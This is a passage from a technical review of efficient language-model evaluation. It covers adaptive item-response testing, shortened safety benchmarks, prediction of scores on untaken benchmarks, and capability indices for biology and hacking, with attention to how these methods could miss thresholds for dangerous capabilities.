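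Zheng and colleagues then gave 38 language models both the full bank and the adaptive test. The adaptive test used 37 items on average and took about 8 minutes per model instead of nearly 7 hours. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The team also reports that both tests ranked the models identically. The adaptive test should not be precise enough for that, because several models ranked next to each other differed by 0.01 or less on the full bank, while each adaptive estimate had a standard error of about 0.3.

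Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built an adaptive test called ATLAS using a much larger set of language models, more than 3,000 from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They calibrated it on 90% of the models and tested it on the rest. ATLAS uses the three-parameter item response model and picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't use a few items too often. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen level, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. Tests averaged between 30 and 89 items, depending on the benchmark and the precision required.

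The table compares the strictest version of ATLAS with 100 random items on three of its five benchmarks. The errors are mean absolute errors in predicting the full score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ATLAS items (average) | ATLAS error | Error with 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

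ATLAS used 30% to 59% fewer items at roughly the same accuracy. It did better at estimating ability (θ), where its error was 7% to 38% lower than with random items. The method is more useful to an evaluator who wants the ability estimate than to one who only wants the percentage score.

The standard error used in the stopping rule also seems too low on two of these benchmarks. If the errors in θ followed a bell curve with a standard error of 0.1, their average size would be about 0.08. The average difference from the estimates based on all the items was 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag. One likely reason is that the standard error formula treats the items' difficulties and discriminations as exact.

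*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) presents Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method for tracking a model during training. The team calibrated six ordinary benchmarks on 102 models and tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. They also scored randomly chosen items with IRT, to separate the effect of IRT scoring from the effect of choosing items adaptively.

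One of their measures of noise is how much a model's score jumps between successive checkpoints, relative to its net change over training. A steady rise would give a value of about 1. With 100 items, the value was 19.8 for random selection, 17.8 for random selection with IRT scoring, and 6.1 for the adaptive test. Most of the reduction in noise therefore came from choosing the items. IRT scoring helped more with predicting a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability.

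The adaptive test also selected fewer mislabelled items. In a set of 100 MMLU items, it included 0.01 on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so they provide little Fisher information and the adaptive test rarely picks them.

### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they held out 10 models at random, calibrated the items on the others and gave the held-out models an adaptive test. They calculated the rank correlation between the adaptive results and the full-benchmark scores, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits. The table gives the shortest adaptive test that reached a correlation of 0.90, and the result for the same number of random items scored by simple percentage.

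| Benchmark | What it measures | Total items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | responses to risky requests | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | responses to hostile dialogues | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | responses to harmful requests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | responses to harmful requests | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
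| SafetyBench | multiple-choice safety questions | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 (never reached 0.90) | 0.97 |
| WMDP-Bio | hazardous biology knowledge | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Only WMDP-Bio measures hazardous knowledge. The first four benchmarks in the table mostly measure propensity, meaning whether a model refuses or gives a safe reply. The most impressive saving, six items instead of 5,694, is therefore a result about behaviour and is weak evidence of how easily an evaluator could shorten a capability test.

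The gain on WMDP-Bio was small. With ten models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the correlation by 0.012, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.86 equals about three such swaps. With 234 items, the adaptive test reached 0.92 and random selection reached 0.91. Fixed tests of 78 items did about as well as random ones, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.87.

The team had little data for calibration, because each split left only 19 of its 29 models. Random items did worse with IRT scoring (0.80) than with simple percentages (0.86), which suggests that the fitted values added error. Even the better result shows only that a short biology quiz can roughly reproduce the order of models on a longer quiz from the same source, which is the easiest target to predict.

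SafetyBench had the same 29 models and nine times as many items. Random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 after about 556 items, but the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000. With so few models, many items would look highly discriminating by luck, and the adaptive test would select them. The items that look best may also not represent the benchmark's seven categories evenly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far more models. They calibrated the items on a random 75% of the models and tested on the other 25%, repeating this for 20 splits. They compared each short test with 100 random sets of items of the same length and used the same regression to convert all the results into full scores. This comparison is fairer than most because the random sets also benefit from the regression.

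About ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% lower error than ten random items. The advantage shrank to 4–21% at 25 items. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection therefore helps most when the test is very short, and may offer no benefit at 50 items.

The team also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each broad trait found in the data. Compared with random items, the test for strictness in refusing lowered the error from 0.062 to 0.047, and the test for truthfulness lowered it from 0.048 to 0.041. The test for handling harm in context lowered it only from 0.067 to 0.065.

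How the average over all eight benchmarks was defined mattered more than which items were chosen. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models do badly on it and well on HarmBench. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard's scale before averaging, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items produced.

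Five of these eight benchmarks cover refusal of harmful requests, and the other three cover excessive refusal, handling of health-related requests and truthfulness. None measures hazardous capability. The results are good evidence that short tests can track a model's propensities, but it is still unknown whether ten items would work as well for a set of hacking tasks.

### Why the savings vary

At their peaks, one item with a = 3 gives as much information as 36 items with a = 0.5. If a benchmark has a few such items among thousands of weak ones, an adaptive test selects them early, while a small random sample mostly misses them. This would explain why six items did so well on AIR-Bench. AIR-Bench had a limited number of good items, though, and random selection caught up at around 50 items.

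If all the items discriminate about equally well, an adaptive test can improve on random selection only by matching item difficulty to the model's ability. In the medical bank, discrimination averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the saving over random selection was correspondingly modest.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking the spread of the discriminations in advance with the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It ranged from 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests to 0.97 on WMDP-Bio, but it was only a rough guide to whether adaptive choice would help. Adaptive choice still helped a lot on SimpleSafetyTests, and it did worse than random selection at larger sizes on SafetyBench, which had the second-highest value (0.93). Part of the high values for WMDP-Bio and SafetyBench may be error, because these benchmarks had the fewest calibration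 models and noise in the estimates increases their spread.

Random selection has another advantage as tests get longer. A random sample represents the whole benchmark, so its error keeps falling as the sample grows. Items chosen for their discrimination can over-represent one topic or style of question, and adding more of these items doesn't necessarily correct the imbalance.

### A good ranking can miss a threshold

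Most of these studies measure success partly or wholly by rank correlation, but a developer with a capability threshold needs to know whether one particular model is above a fixed level. Suppose three models have full scores of 66%, 69% and 72%, and the threshold is 70%. An easy short test that adds 5 points to each score would put all three models above the threshold, while a hard one that subtracts 5 points would put them all below it. The rank correlation with the full scores is 1 in both cases because the order of the models doesn't change.

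Ling and colleagues show why such shared errors are common. Models tend to pass and fail the same items, so an unlucky subset is too easy or too hard for all of them at once. If N is the number of items in the benchmark, k the number in the subset and M the number of models, the standard deviation of the shared error is

s = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where σ is the spread of one model's item scores and ρ is the average correlation between two models' answers. For 40 of the 408 WMDP chemistry items, 13 models with scores around 62% and an assumed ρ of 0.4, s is about 4.9 points. Testing more models hardly helps, because s would still be about 4.6 points with an unlimited number of them. Most random subsets give small errors, but Ling and colleagues found a long tail of bad draws, and anyone who reuses a bad fixed subset repeats its error with every model.

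IRT scoring can correct for an easy or hard subset of items if the calibration is accurate, but the evaluator still has to convert the threshold into a value of θ.

Even when the goal is only to rank models, a single correlation can hide the comparisons that matter most. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how often fixed short tests put pairs of models in the right order, using up to 300 calibration models. With ten items, no method correctly ranked at least 80% of the pairs that were 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Close pairs often needed 250 items to reach that threshold, and at that length choosing items at random was competitive with the other methods. Among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 25 items were too few to rank 51% of the pairs reliably.

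A developer comparing a new model with a predecessor already judged safe to release would face a similar problem, since the two may differ by only a few points. If the aim is only to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold, a test can instead stop once that is clear.

### What calibration costs

Adaptive testing saves questions only after someone has run many models on the full benchmark. This can be cheap for multiple-choice questions. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 and one day running 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, collecting roughly 370,000 answers. They took the results for their other four benchmarks from a public collection, and the fitting and analysis took an hour or two on ordinary processors.

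If no results exist yet, calibrating the short test on 29 models takes 29 full runs of WMDP-Bio. Each later 78-item test saves about 94% of a full run, so the evaluator breaks even after about 31 more models, assuming every model costs the same to run. A company that tests many checkpoints could reach that number quickly, but an institute that tests a few major releases a year might not reach it before the calibration is out of date.

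Agent tasks take much more running time to calibrate. Reflection AI's DNA-fragment task takes up to 75 agent-hours per model, so running 29 models would take up to 2,175 agent-hours. That would produce calibrated values for only ten target sequences, which leaves few items for an adaptive test to select from. Short tests therefore tend to be easiest to build for evaluations that already take little time to run.

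Calibration also becomes less accurate as new models appear. In one test of ATLAS, Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in the predicted score was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 when they split the models at random. The error was also 4.4 points when they held out 321 models from the Mixtral family, so testing an unfamiliar type of model can increase the error as much as testing a newer one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise say future models will need their own calibration.

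Adaptive testing saves the fewest items on the strongest models, because a bank may have few items hard enough for them. The hardest item in the medical bank had a difficulty of 1.44, but OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25. Its adaptive test took 73 items, compared with 23 for the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hofmann and colleagues describe a more basic limit. Items that every calibration model failed all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data can't distinguish them. A model stronger than all the calibration models soon reaches those items, and the test then has no good way to choose among them or measure how much stronger the model is.

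## Predicting scores on benchmarks a model has never taken

The short tests described so far predict a model's score on the rest of the benchmark their items come from. A developer might also want to use cheap benchmarks to estimate a model's score on a different evaluation it hasn't taken. This works only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others.

### Why benchmark scores move together

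Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. An evaluator can therefore use a coding benchmark to predict a model's rank in maths nearly as well as its rank on another coding benchmark.

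Epoch warns that these correlations come from few models and that release dates can inflate them. Models released years apart differ on nearly everything, so they rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Epoch's data includes METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete) for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that some models rank differently on different benchmarks.

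The inflation can be large. Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores on two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3, and that the yearly averages on both benchmarks rise in step, adding 4 to each variance and to the covariance. Across all years the covariance is 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 and each variance is 5, so the correlation is 0.86. For a developer comparing a new model with rivals from the same year, the relevant correlation is still 0.3.

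Researchers summarise the correlations among dozens of benchmarks by looking for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between models. In the data of Krumdick and colleagues, one dimension explained almost 70% of the variance, and at most three explained more than they would in random data. In an older study of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dimension that explained 85%. Psychologists call a dominant dimension like this a general factor, a term that describes the pattern in the scores without specifying its cause.

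Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto turned the pattern into a forecasting method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Observational scaling laws use the benchmark scores of existing models instead, so fitting them doesn't require training new models. The researchers compressed each model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks into a few capability measures, then fitted a curve from those measures to performance on a separate target task. Most later methods also infer a few abilities from known scores, then use those abilities to predict the missing scores.

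### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest version uses a single ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, as Epoch AI describes it, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It applies the S-shaped curve of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Ignoring guessing,

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

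The models don't all need to have taken the same benchmarks. If some models took only an easy benchmark and others took only a hard one, the results of models that took both show how much harder the second is, which puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI first fitted the curves to around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, with data up to November 2025. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives a model an index only if the model has at least four benchmark results.

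An evaluator can use the curve to predict a model's score. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1 per index point. A model with an index of 150 should then score σ(0.5), or 62%, and a model with an index of 155 should score 73%. The index is less useful at the ends of the curve, because a wide range of capabilities correspond to scores near 0% or 100%.

Epoch's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are partly circular because the same benchmarks are used to calculate the index. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. This matters for dangerous capabilities because someone could train a mediocre general model heavily on virology. Epoch publishes separate indices for some fields, including hacking, but these help only if the model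 has taken benchmarks in that field.

### Sixteen items and 112 held-out tasks

Krumdick and colleagues tested prediction across tasks on a much larger scale than earlier studies, which typically used hand-picked pairs of tasks. Their 109,564 items come from 163 tasks in 27 datasets, and all 65 models answered every item. A typical run went as follows:

1. Choose 55 models at random for calibration and keep the other 10 for testing.
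2. Choose 16 tasks at random from which the test models may answer items, and hold out 112 others.
3. Calibrate every item, including those in the held-out tasks, on the answers of the 55 models.
4. Give a test model a few items from the 16 tasks and estimate its abilities.
5. Use those abilities to calculate its chance of passing each item in the held-out tasks, average the chances for each task, and compare the result with the model's real score on 128 items.

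The team repeated this for 20 random divisions of the models. The mean absolute error on the held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 chosen items and below 6 after 128.

Some of that error comes from noise in the scores being predicted. If a model would pass 70% of a task's items in the long run, its score on 128 of them has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a predictor that knew the long-run score would miss the observed one by about 3 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average miss of 7 points from the observed score corresponds to an average miss of about 6 points from the long-run score.

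### Choosing items that reduce prediction error

When an adaptive test measures one ability, it picks the item with the most Fisher information. When it measures several, this rule can waste questions by picking items that are very informative about an ability the held-out tasks hardly require. Krumdick and colleagues instead use V-optimality, which picks the item expected to most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions.

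Suppose a model's log odds of passing a held-out item are θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ plus a constant, where θ₁ is its reading ability and θ₂ is its mathematical ability. The evaluator's uncertainties about the two abilities are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the predicted log odds is then 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25. The evaluator can ask one of two other items, and the model has an even chance of passing either.

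| Item asked | Fisher information | Variance of that ability afterwards | Variance of the prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading item, discrimination 1 | 0.25 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 |
| Maths item, discrimination 2 | 1.00 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.125 |

The reading item is the better choice even though the maths item has four times as much Fisher information. V-optimality makes this comparison across all target items at once, so it tends to favour questions that test abilities many tasks share.

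The team also divided each item's value by the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it was expected to use. For GPT-4o, an average item from one table-reasoning task uses 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions. Taking token use into account cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing items only because they used the fewest tokens worked badly, because those items gave too little information.

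With 16 items, a statistical model with a single ability predicted scores about as well overall as the one with several, which suggests that the 16-item result comes mostly from the general factor. With 128 items, the version with several abilities had a lower error on every task. The hardest language model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developer had specialised in mathematics. Adding abilities greatly reduced the prediction error for this model even with 16 items, so extra abilities may be most useful for predicting the scores of specialised models.

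### How new the held-out tasks were

A task counted as held out if the tested model had not answered any of its items. The 55 calibration models had answered every item, so the method can't predict scores on a benchmark that no earlier model has taken. A developer would have to run a dangerous-capability evaluation on dozens of earlier models before predicting a new model's score on it.

Many held-out tasks also closely resembled tasks the model had already taken. Krumdick and colleagues split the tasks at random, and their 163 tasks include every MMLU subject as a separate task. Roughly 40 of the 128 tasks large enough to use are MMLU subjects, so a random draw of 16 would include about five of them on average. The evaluator might see a model's answers on conceptual physics and then predict its score on high-school physics. In other tasks, a model must track three, five or seven shuffled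 objects, and only that number differs between tasks. Holding out whole datasets would be a stricter test, and the error would probably be larger.

The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they cost more to run and add settings such as the amount of reasoning. The strongest models in the data are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small extra experiment used scores on eight tasks to predict scores on eight others for one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the predictions were not significantly less accurate when the model reasoned. All 16 tasks came from different datasets, which avoided the problem of sister subjects, but one model is not enough to settle either question.

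Nearly all the tasks are short and have a clear right answer. Krumdick and colleagues say that planning over many steps or using tools in complex ways may require abilities their items don't cover. Many dangerous-capability evaluations are agent tasks of this kind, so the 7-point figure is good evidence about predicting scores on one ordinary quiz from scores on others, but much weaker evidence about predicting scores on hacking exercises.

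### Filling in a table of published scores

Krumdick and colleagues needed every model's answer to every item, but published results usually give only total scores, and most models have no score on most benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried to predict the missing scores from the published ones. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covers 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

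Their method, BenchPress, is a form of matrix completion, a technique that recommender systems use to guess how someone would rate a film from their other ratings. It first converts percentages to log odds and puts every benchmark on a common scale. The prediction for a model on a benchmark is then

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model's offset measures how far it is above or below average on the benchmarks it has taken. The two u values describe the model's particular strengths, and the two v values describe how much those strengths affect its score on a given benchmark. If a model is 0.8 units above average overall and relatively strong at coding, the last two terms might add 0.3 on a coding benchmark and subtract 0.3 on a maths contest. The program finds the u and v values that best reproduce the known scores, then uses them to calculate the missing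 scores.

The researchers tried different numbers of dimensions and got the smallest errors with two. The first dimension roughly orders models by overall capability. The second has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and benchmarks for web-search agents and competition maths at the other.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Using each benchmark's average as the prediction for every model gave an error of about 10 points. A few of BenchPress's errors were very large, though, and an interval had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. If BenchPress predicts 60%, the true score could easily be anywhere from 47% to 73%. This accuracy is enough to decide which benchmarks to run first, but for most models it couldn't rule out a score above a 70% threshold.

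The study's best-known result is that a model's scores on five benchmarks can predict the rest of its scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The five are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The 3.9-point figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and because they counted each model's known scores on those five as predictions with zero error.

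An ordinary language model can also predict missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of the five most similar models and asked it to guess the missing one. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points, almost the same as BenchPress's, when the names were hidden. The names probably helped because GPT-5.5 had learned about many of these models and benchmarks in training.

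#### Which models BenchPress cannot predict

For 10 of the 84 models, the median error was more than 15% of the true score. Predictions tended to be worse for models with few known scores, for weaker models and for models that don't reason before answering. They also got worse when the researchers removed every model whose scores correlated with the target model's at 0.95 or more. Removing all other models from the target's developer had no clear effect, so BenchPress seems to depend on finding models with similar scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that it can't reliably predict the scores of a model with an unusual profile and no similar model in the table. A model trained to be unusually good at one hazardous skill would fit that description.

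The benchmarks also vary in how strongly they correlate with one another. Most correlate closely with at least one other, and the median correlation with the closest match is 0.97. Some of these high correlations are probably accidents of small samples. For instance, a benchmark of professional work and a benchmark of web search correlate at 0.99, but only five models, all at the frontier, have scores on both. A suite of safety tests had the lowest correlation with its closest match, at 0.62.

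Another limitation is that the researchers could only check predictions against published scores, about four in five of which came from the model's own developer. Developers choose which benchmarks to report. If they tend to leave out results that look odd or alarming, the prediction errors would be larger on unpublished scores than on published ones.

#### Using the answers as well as the scores

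Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, use the text of a model's stored answers to predict its score on a task it hasn't taken. Their method converts questions and answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similarly two models respond to similar questions. It uses these measurements to place models on a map, with those that answer alike close together. It then predicts a model's score on the new task from the scores of models near it on the map.

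They compared this with matrix completion on two collections of results, hiding about half of the scores. On one collection, with 45 models and 16 tasks, the mean absolute error was 7.0 points, compared with 9.6 for matrix completion. On the other, with 93 models and 18 tasks, the errors were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.5. The answers helped more when only ten models from that collection were available, with an error of 12.0 compared with 13.9 for matrix completion. This advantage with few models could be useful for dangerous-capability evaluations, which few models have taken. But the method needs the stored answers, and developers may be unwilling to share those from hazardous tests.

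These are mean errors, which a few large misses can raise a lot, so they aren't directly comparable with BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points.

### The general factor may stand for model size

Larger language models do better on almost every benchmark, so scores from a mix of small and large models will correlate strongly across benchmarks even if nothing else connects the skills. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers have largely been measuring this effect of size. Factor analysis comes from the study of human abilities, where nothing corresponds to a parameter count. When researchers apply it to language models without including their size, it tends to produce a dominant factor that is mostly a proxy for size.

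Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 and each correlates at 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. Among models of equal size, the correlation would be

(0.73 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.03

In that case, an evaluator who already knew the model's size would learn almost nothing from a high score on one benchmark about its score on the other.

Kearns thinks observational scaling laws have the same problem, because the first capability measure they extract also tracks model size. He adds that they ignore measurement error, so the extracted capabilities fit the quirks of the benchmarks used. As a remedy, he proposes the structured capabilities model, in which size helps predict a model's capabilities and those capabilities predict its scores, allowing for error from faulty or noisy benchmarks. Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. His version no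 longer had the dominant factor, and it predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, also build size into the abilities, and they add the model's family, meaning a group such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2 whose members share an architecture and training methods. A model's abilities are

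θ = α + βx

where x contains its size and the amount of training data, β is the effect of these on each ability, and α is what the family contributes. Two models of equal size and with equal amounts of data can then have different abilities if one family makes better use of its resources.

For predicting scores alone, it may not matter much whether the general factor represents ability or size. A proxy for size will predict well as long as larger models are better at everything. It will fail when a model's skill doesn't match its size, for example if a developer trains a small model intensively on laboratory protocols. That model's general benchmark scores would be low, so the prediction for a biology evaluation would be too low.

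The remedy is also hard to apply to frontier models, which matter most, because their developers rarely disclose their size. Only 25 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table have a known parameter count. Kearns, like Cai and colleagues, used a leaderboard of open models, whose sizes are public.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Developers most need a forecast of dangerous capabilities when a new model is stronger than all earlier ones, and the predictor then has to extrapolate beyond its data. Krumdick and colleagues chose their test models at random, so most were no stronger than the best calibration models.

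Extrapolating an S-shaped curve from its lower end is very error-prone. Suppose two older models, one unit of ability apart, score 2% and 4% on a difficult 100-item benchmark. A logistic curve through those points predicts that a model three units stronger than the better one will score 26%. If the better model had passed six items instead of four, the same calculation would predict 66%. Two lucky answers could make the difference between a reassuring forecast and an alarming one. Models often score this low at first on hard evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

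Of these studies, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comes closest to a direct test. They predicted benchmark scores for 27 models released between early 2025 and the release of GPT-5.1, using some known scores from each model and data from other models only if they were released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score from the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

The last two figures are too favorable because the researchers again counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so once ten were known, nearly half of its errors were zero by definition, and its median error was 0.5. Counting known scores this way distorts the median less for models with many scores. With ten scores known, the median error was 4.2 for GPT-5 (67 scores) and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores).

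Newer models are also not always stronger. The 27 models include GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, small, cheap versions that were weaker than some models already in the table. The errors for the few models that did advance the frontier would be more relevant. GPT-5 is the clearest case. With one known score, its median error was 14.0 points, the second highest of the 27, but this fell to 4.7 with five known scores.

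In another experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted all 84 models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third, using three known scores for each model. The predictions were significantly better when they trained the method on the middle third rather than the oldest. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, which found that benchmark predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to the models used to fit the predictor.

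The BenchPress researchers consider observational scaling laws a better fit than their own method for a model stronger than any in the table, because these laws describe how performance on a task rises with capability. When the goal was only to fill in missing scores, the laws did worse, with a median error of 5.9 points at best, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. The laws also need a nearly complete set of standard benchmark results, so the researchers had to fill gaps in the table before using them.

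The results for new releases suggest that running a few benchmarks on the new model helps a developer more than adding more old models to the data. A few scores can show how strong the model is in general, but not how steeply performance rises on a hazardous task where every earlier model scored close to zero.

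## Whether hazardous tasks follow general ability

The evidence that a model's score on one benchmark can be predicted from its scores on others comes mostly from ordinary tasks such as reading, mathematics and coding. If biology, chemistry and hacking tasks draw on the same abilities, a developer could estimate much of a model's dangerous capability from benchmarks it runs anyway. Several organisations already summarise a model's ability in a hazardous field as one number, which assumes that scores within the field rise and fall together.

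### Indices for biology and hacking

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index on its "Trends in Biology" dashboard, using the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Its benchmarks range from the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory knowledge, to the agent tasks of ABC-Bench. SecureBio uses the dashboard to follow progress and to notice when a test has become too easy. In its announcement, SecureBio does not report trying to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the fit. That check would be useful because Beam's ranks on a pathogen quiz and on DNA-design tasks were far apart.

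Epoch AI's general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate Cyber ECI, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch first refits the general index with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. It then holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates every model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Finally, it rescales the results to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. An evaluator can use the Cyber ECI to compare two models' hacking ability, but because of the rescaling, it can't show whether hacking is improving faster than other skills. The documentation gives uncertainty intervals but reports no test on held-out cyber tasks.

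Epoch first used the Cyber ECI to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was a real jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The roughly fifteen benchmarks behind that estimate mostly measured exploit development, which means turning a known software weakness into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a weakness, but Epoch knew of no benchmark for this that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at published vulnerabilities instead. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. A high Cyber ECI is good evidence of skill at exploit development but much weaker evidence of skill at finding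 vulnerabilities.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fitted one-parameter IRT models to results on individual questions and tasks, with separate fits for overall and cyber ability. CAISI also used IRT to shorten a hacking test. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and estimated that it would score 32% on the full set. This is a practical use of a short test on a hazardous skill, but it predicted only the results on the rest of the same benchmark.

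CAISI's published scores also allow a rough test of whether scores on one hacking benchmark predict scores on another. If both benchmarks measure the same ability, the gap in log odds between two models should be about the same on each. ExploitBench tests exploit development against Chrome's JavaScript engine. The last column of the table predicts each model's CTF-Archive score by taking Opus 4.8's score there and adding the model's lead or deficit relative to Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, in log odds.

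| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | CTF-Archive predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | (starting point) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 29% |

The prediction is almost exact for Mythos Preview, which shares a developer with Opus 4.8. It is 10 points too low for GLM-5.2 and 19 points too low for GPT-5.5. The standard errors on the CTF-Archive scores, about 3 points, are far too small to explain these gaps. A proper fit might predict the scores better, because this calculation treats each benchmark as a single item and CAISI gave the models different budgets on the two benchmarks. Still, results on two hacking tests can diverge by more than many successive models differ.

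### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version of the Epoch index fitted to the company's own data. The data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic applies the AECI to its threshold for automated AI research, but not to its biology or hacking thresholds.

One criterion for that threshold is whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the index scores of its frontier models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the gains to human researchers' advances, based on interviews whose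 details it keeps private. It also argued that the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, and so can't be used to measure what the model will contribute to later ones.

Anthropic tested how stable the slope was by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index with only the data available at each past release. These checks test the trend in the index, but they don't establish that the index predicts scores on hazardous tasks left out of the fit. Anthropic also warns that few of its benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score is very uncertain. The next release, Opus 4.7, fit the older trend. It scored about one point above the line through earlier models, within the margin of error, according to a passage from its system card quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*.

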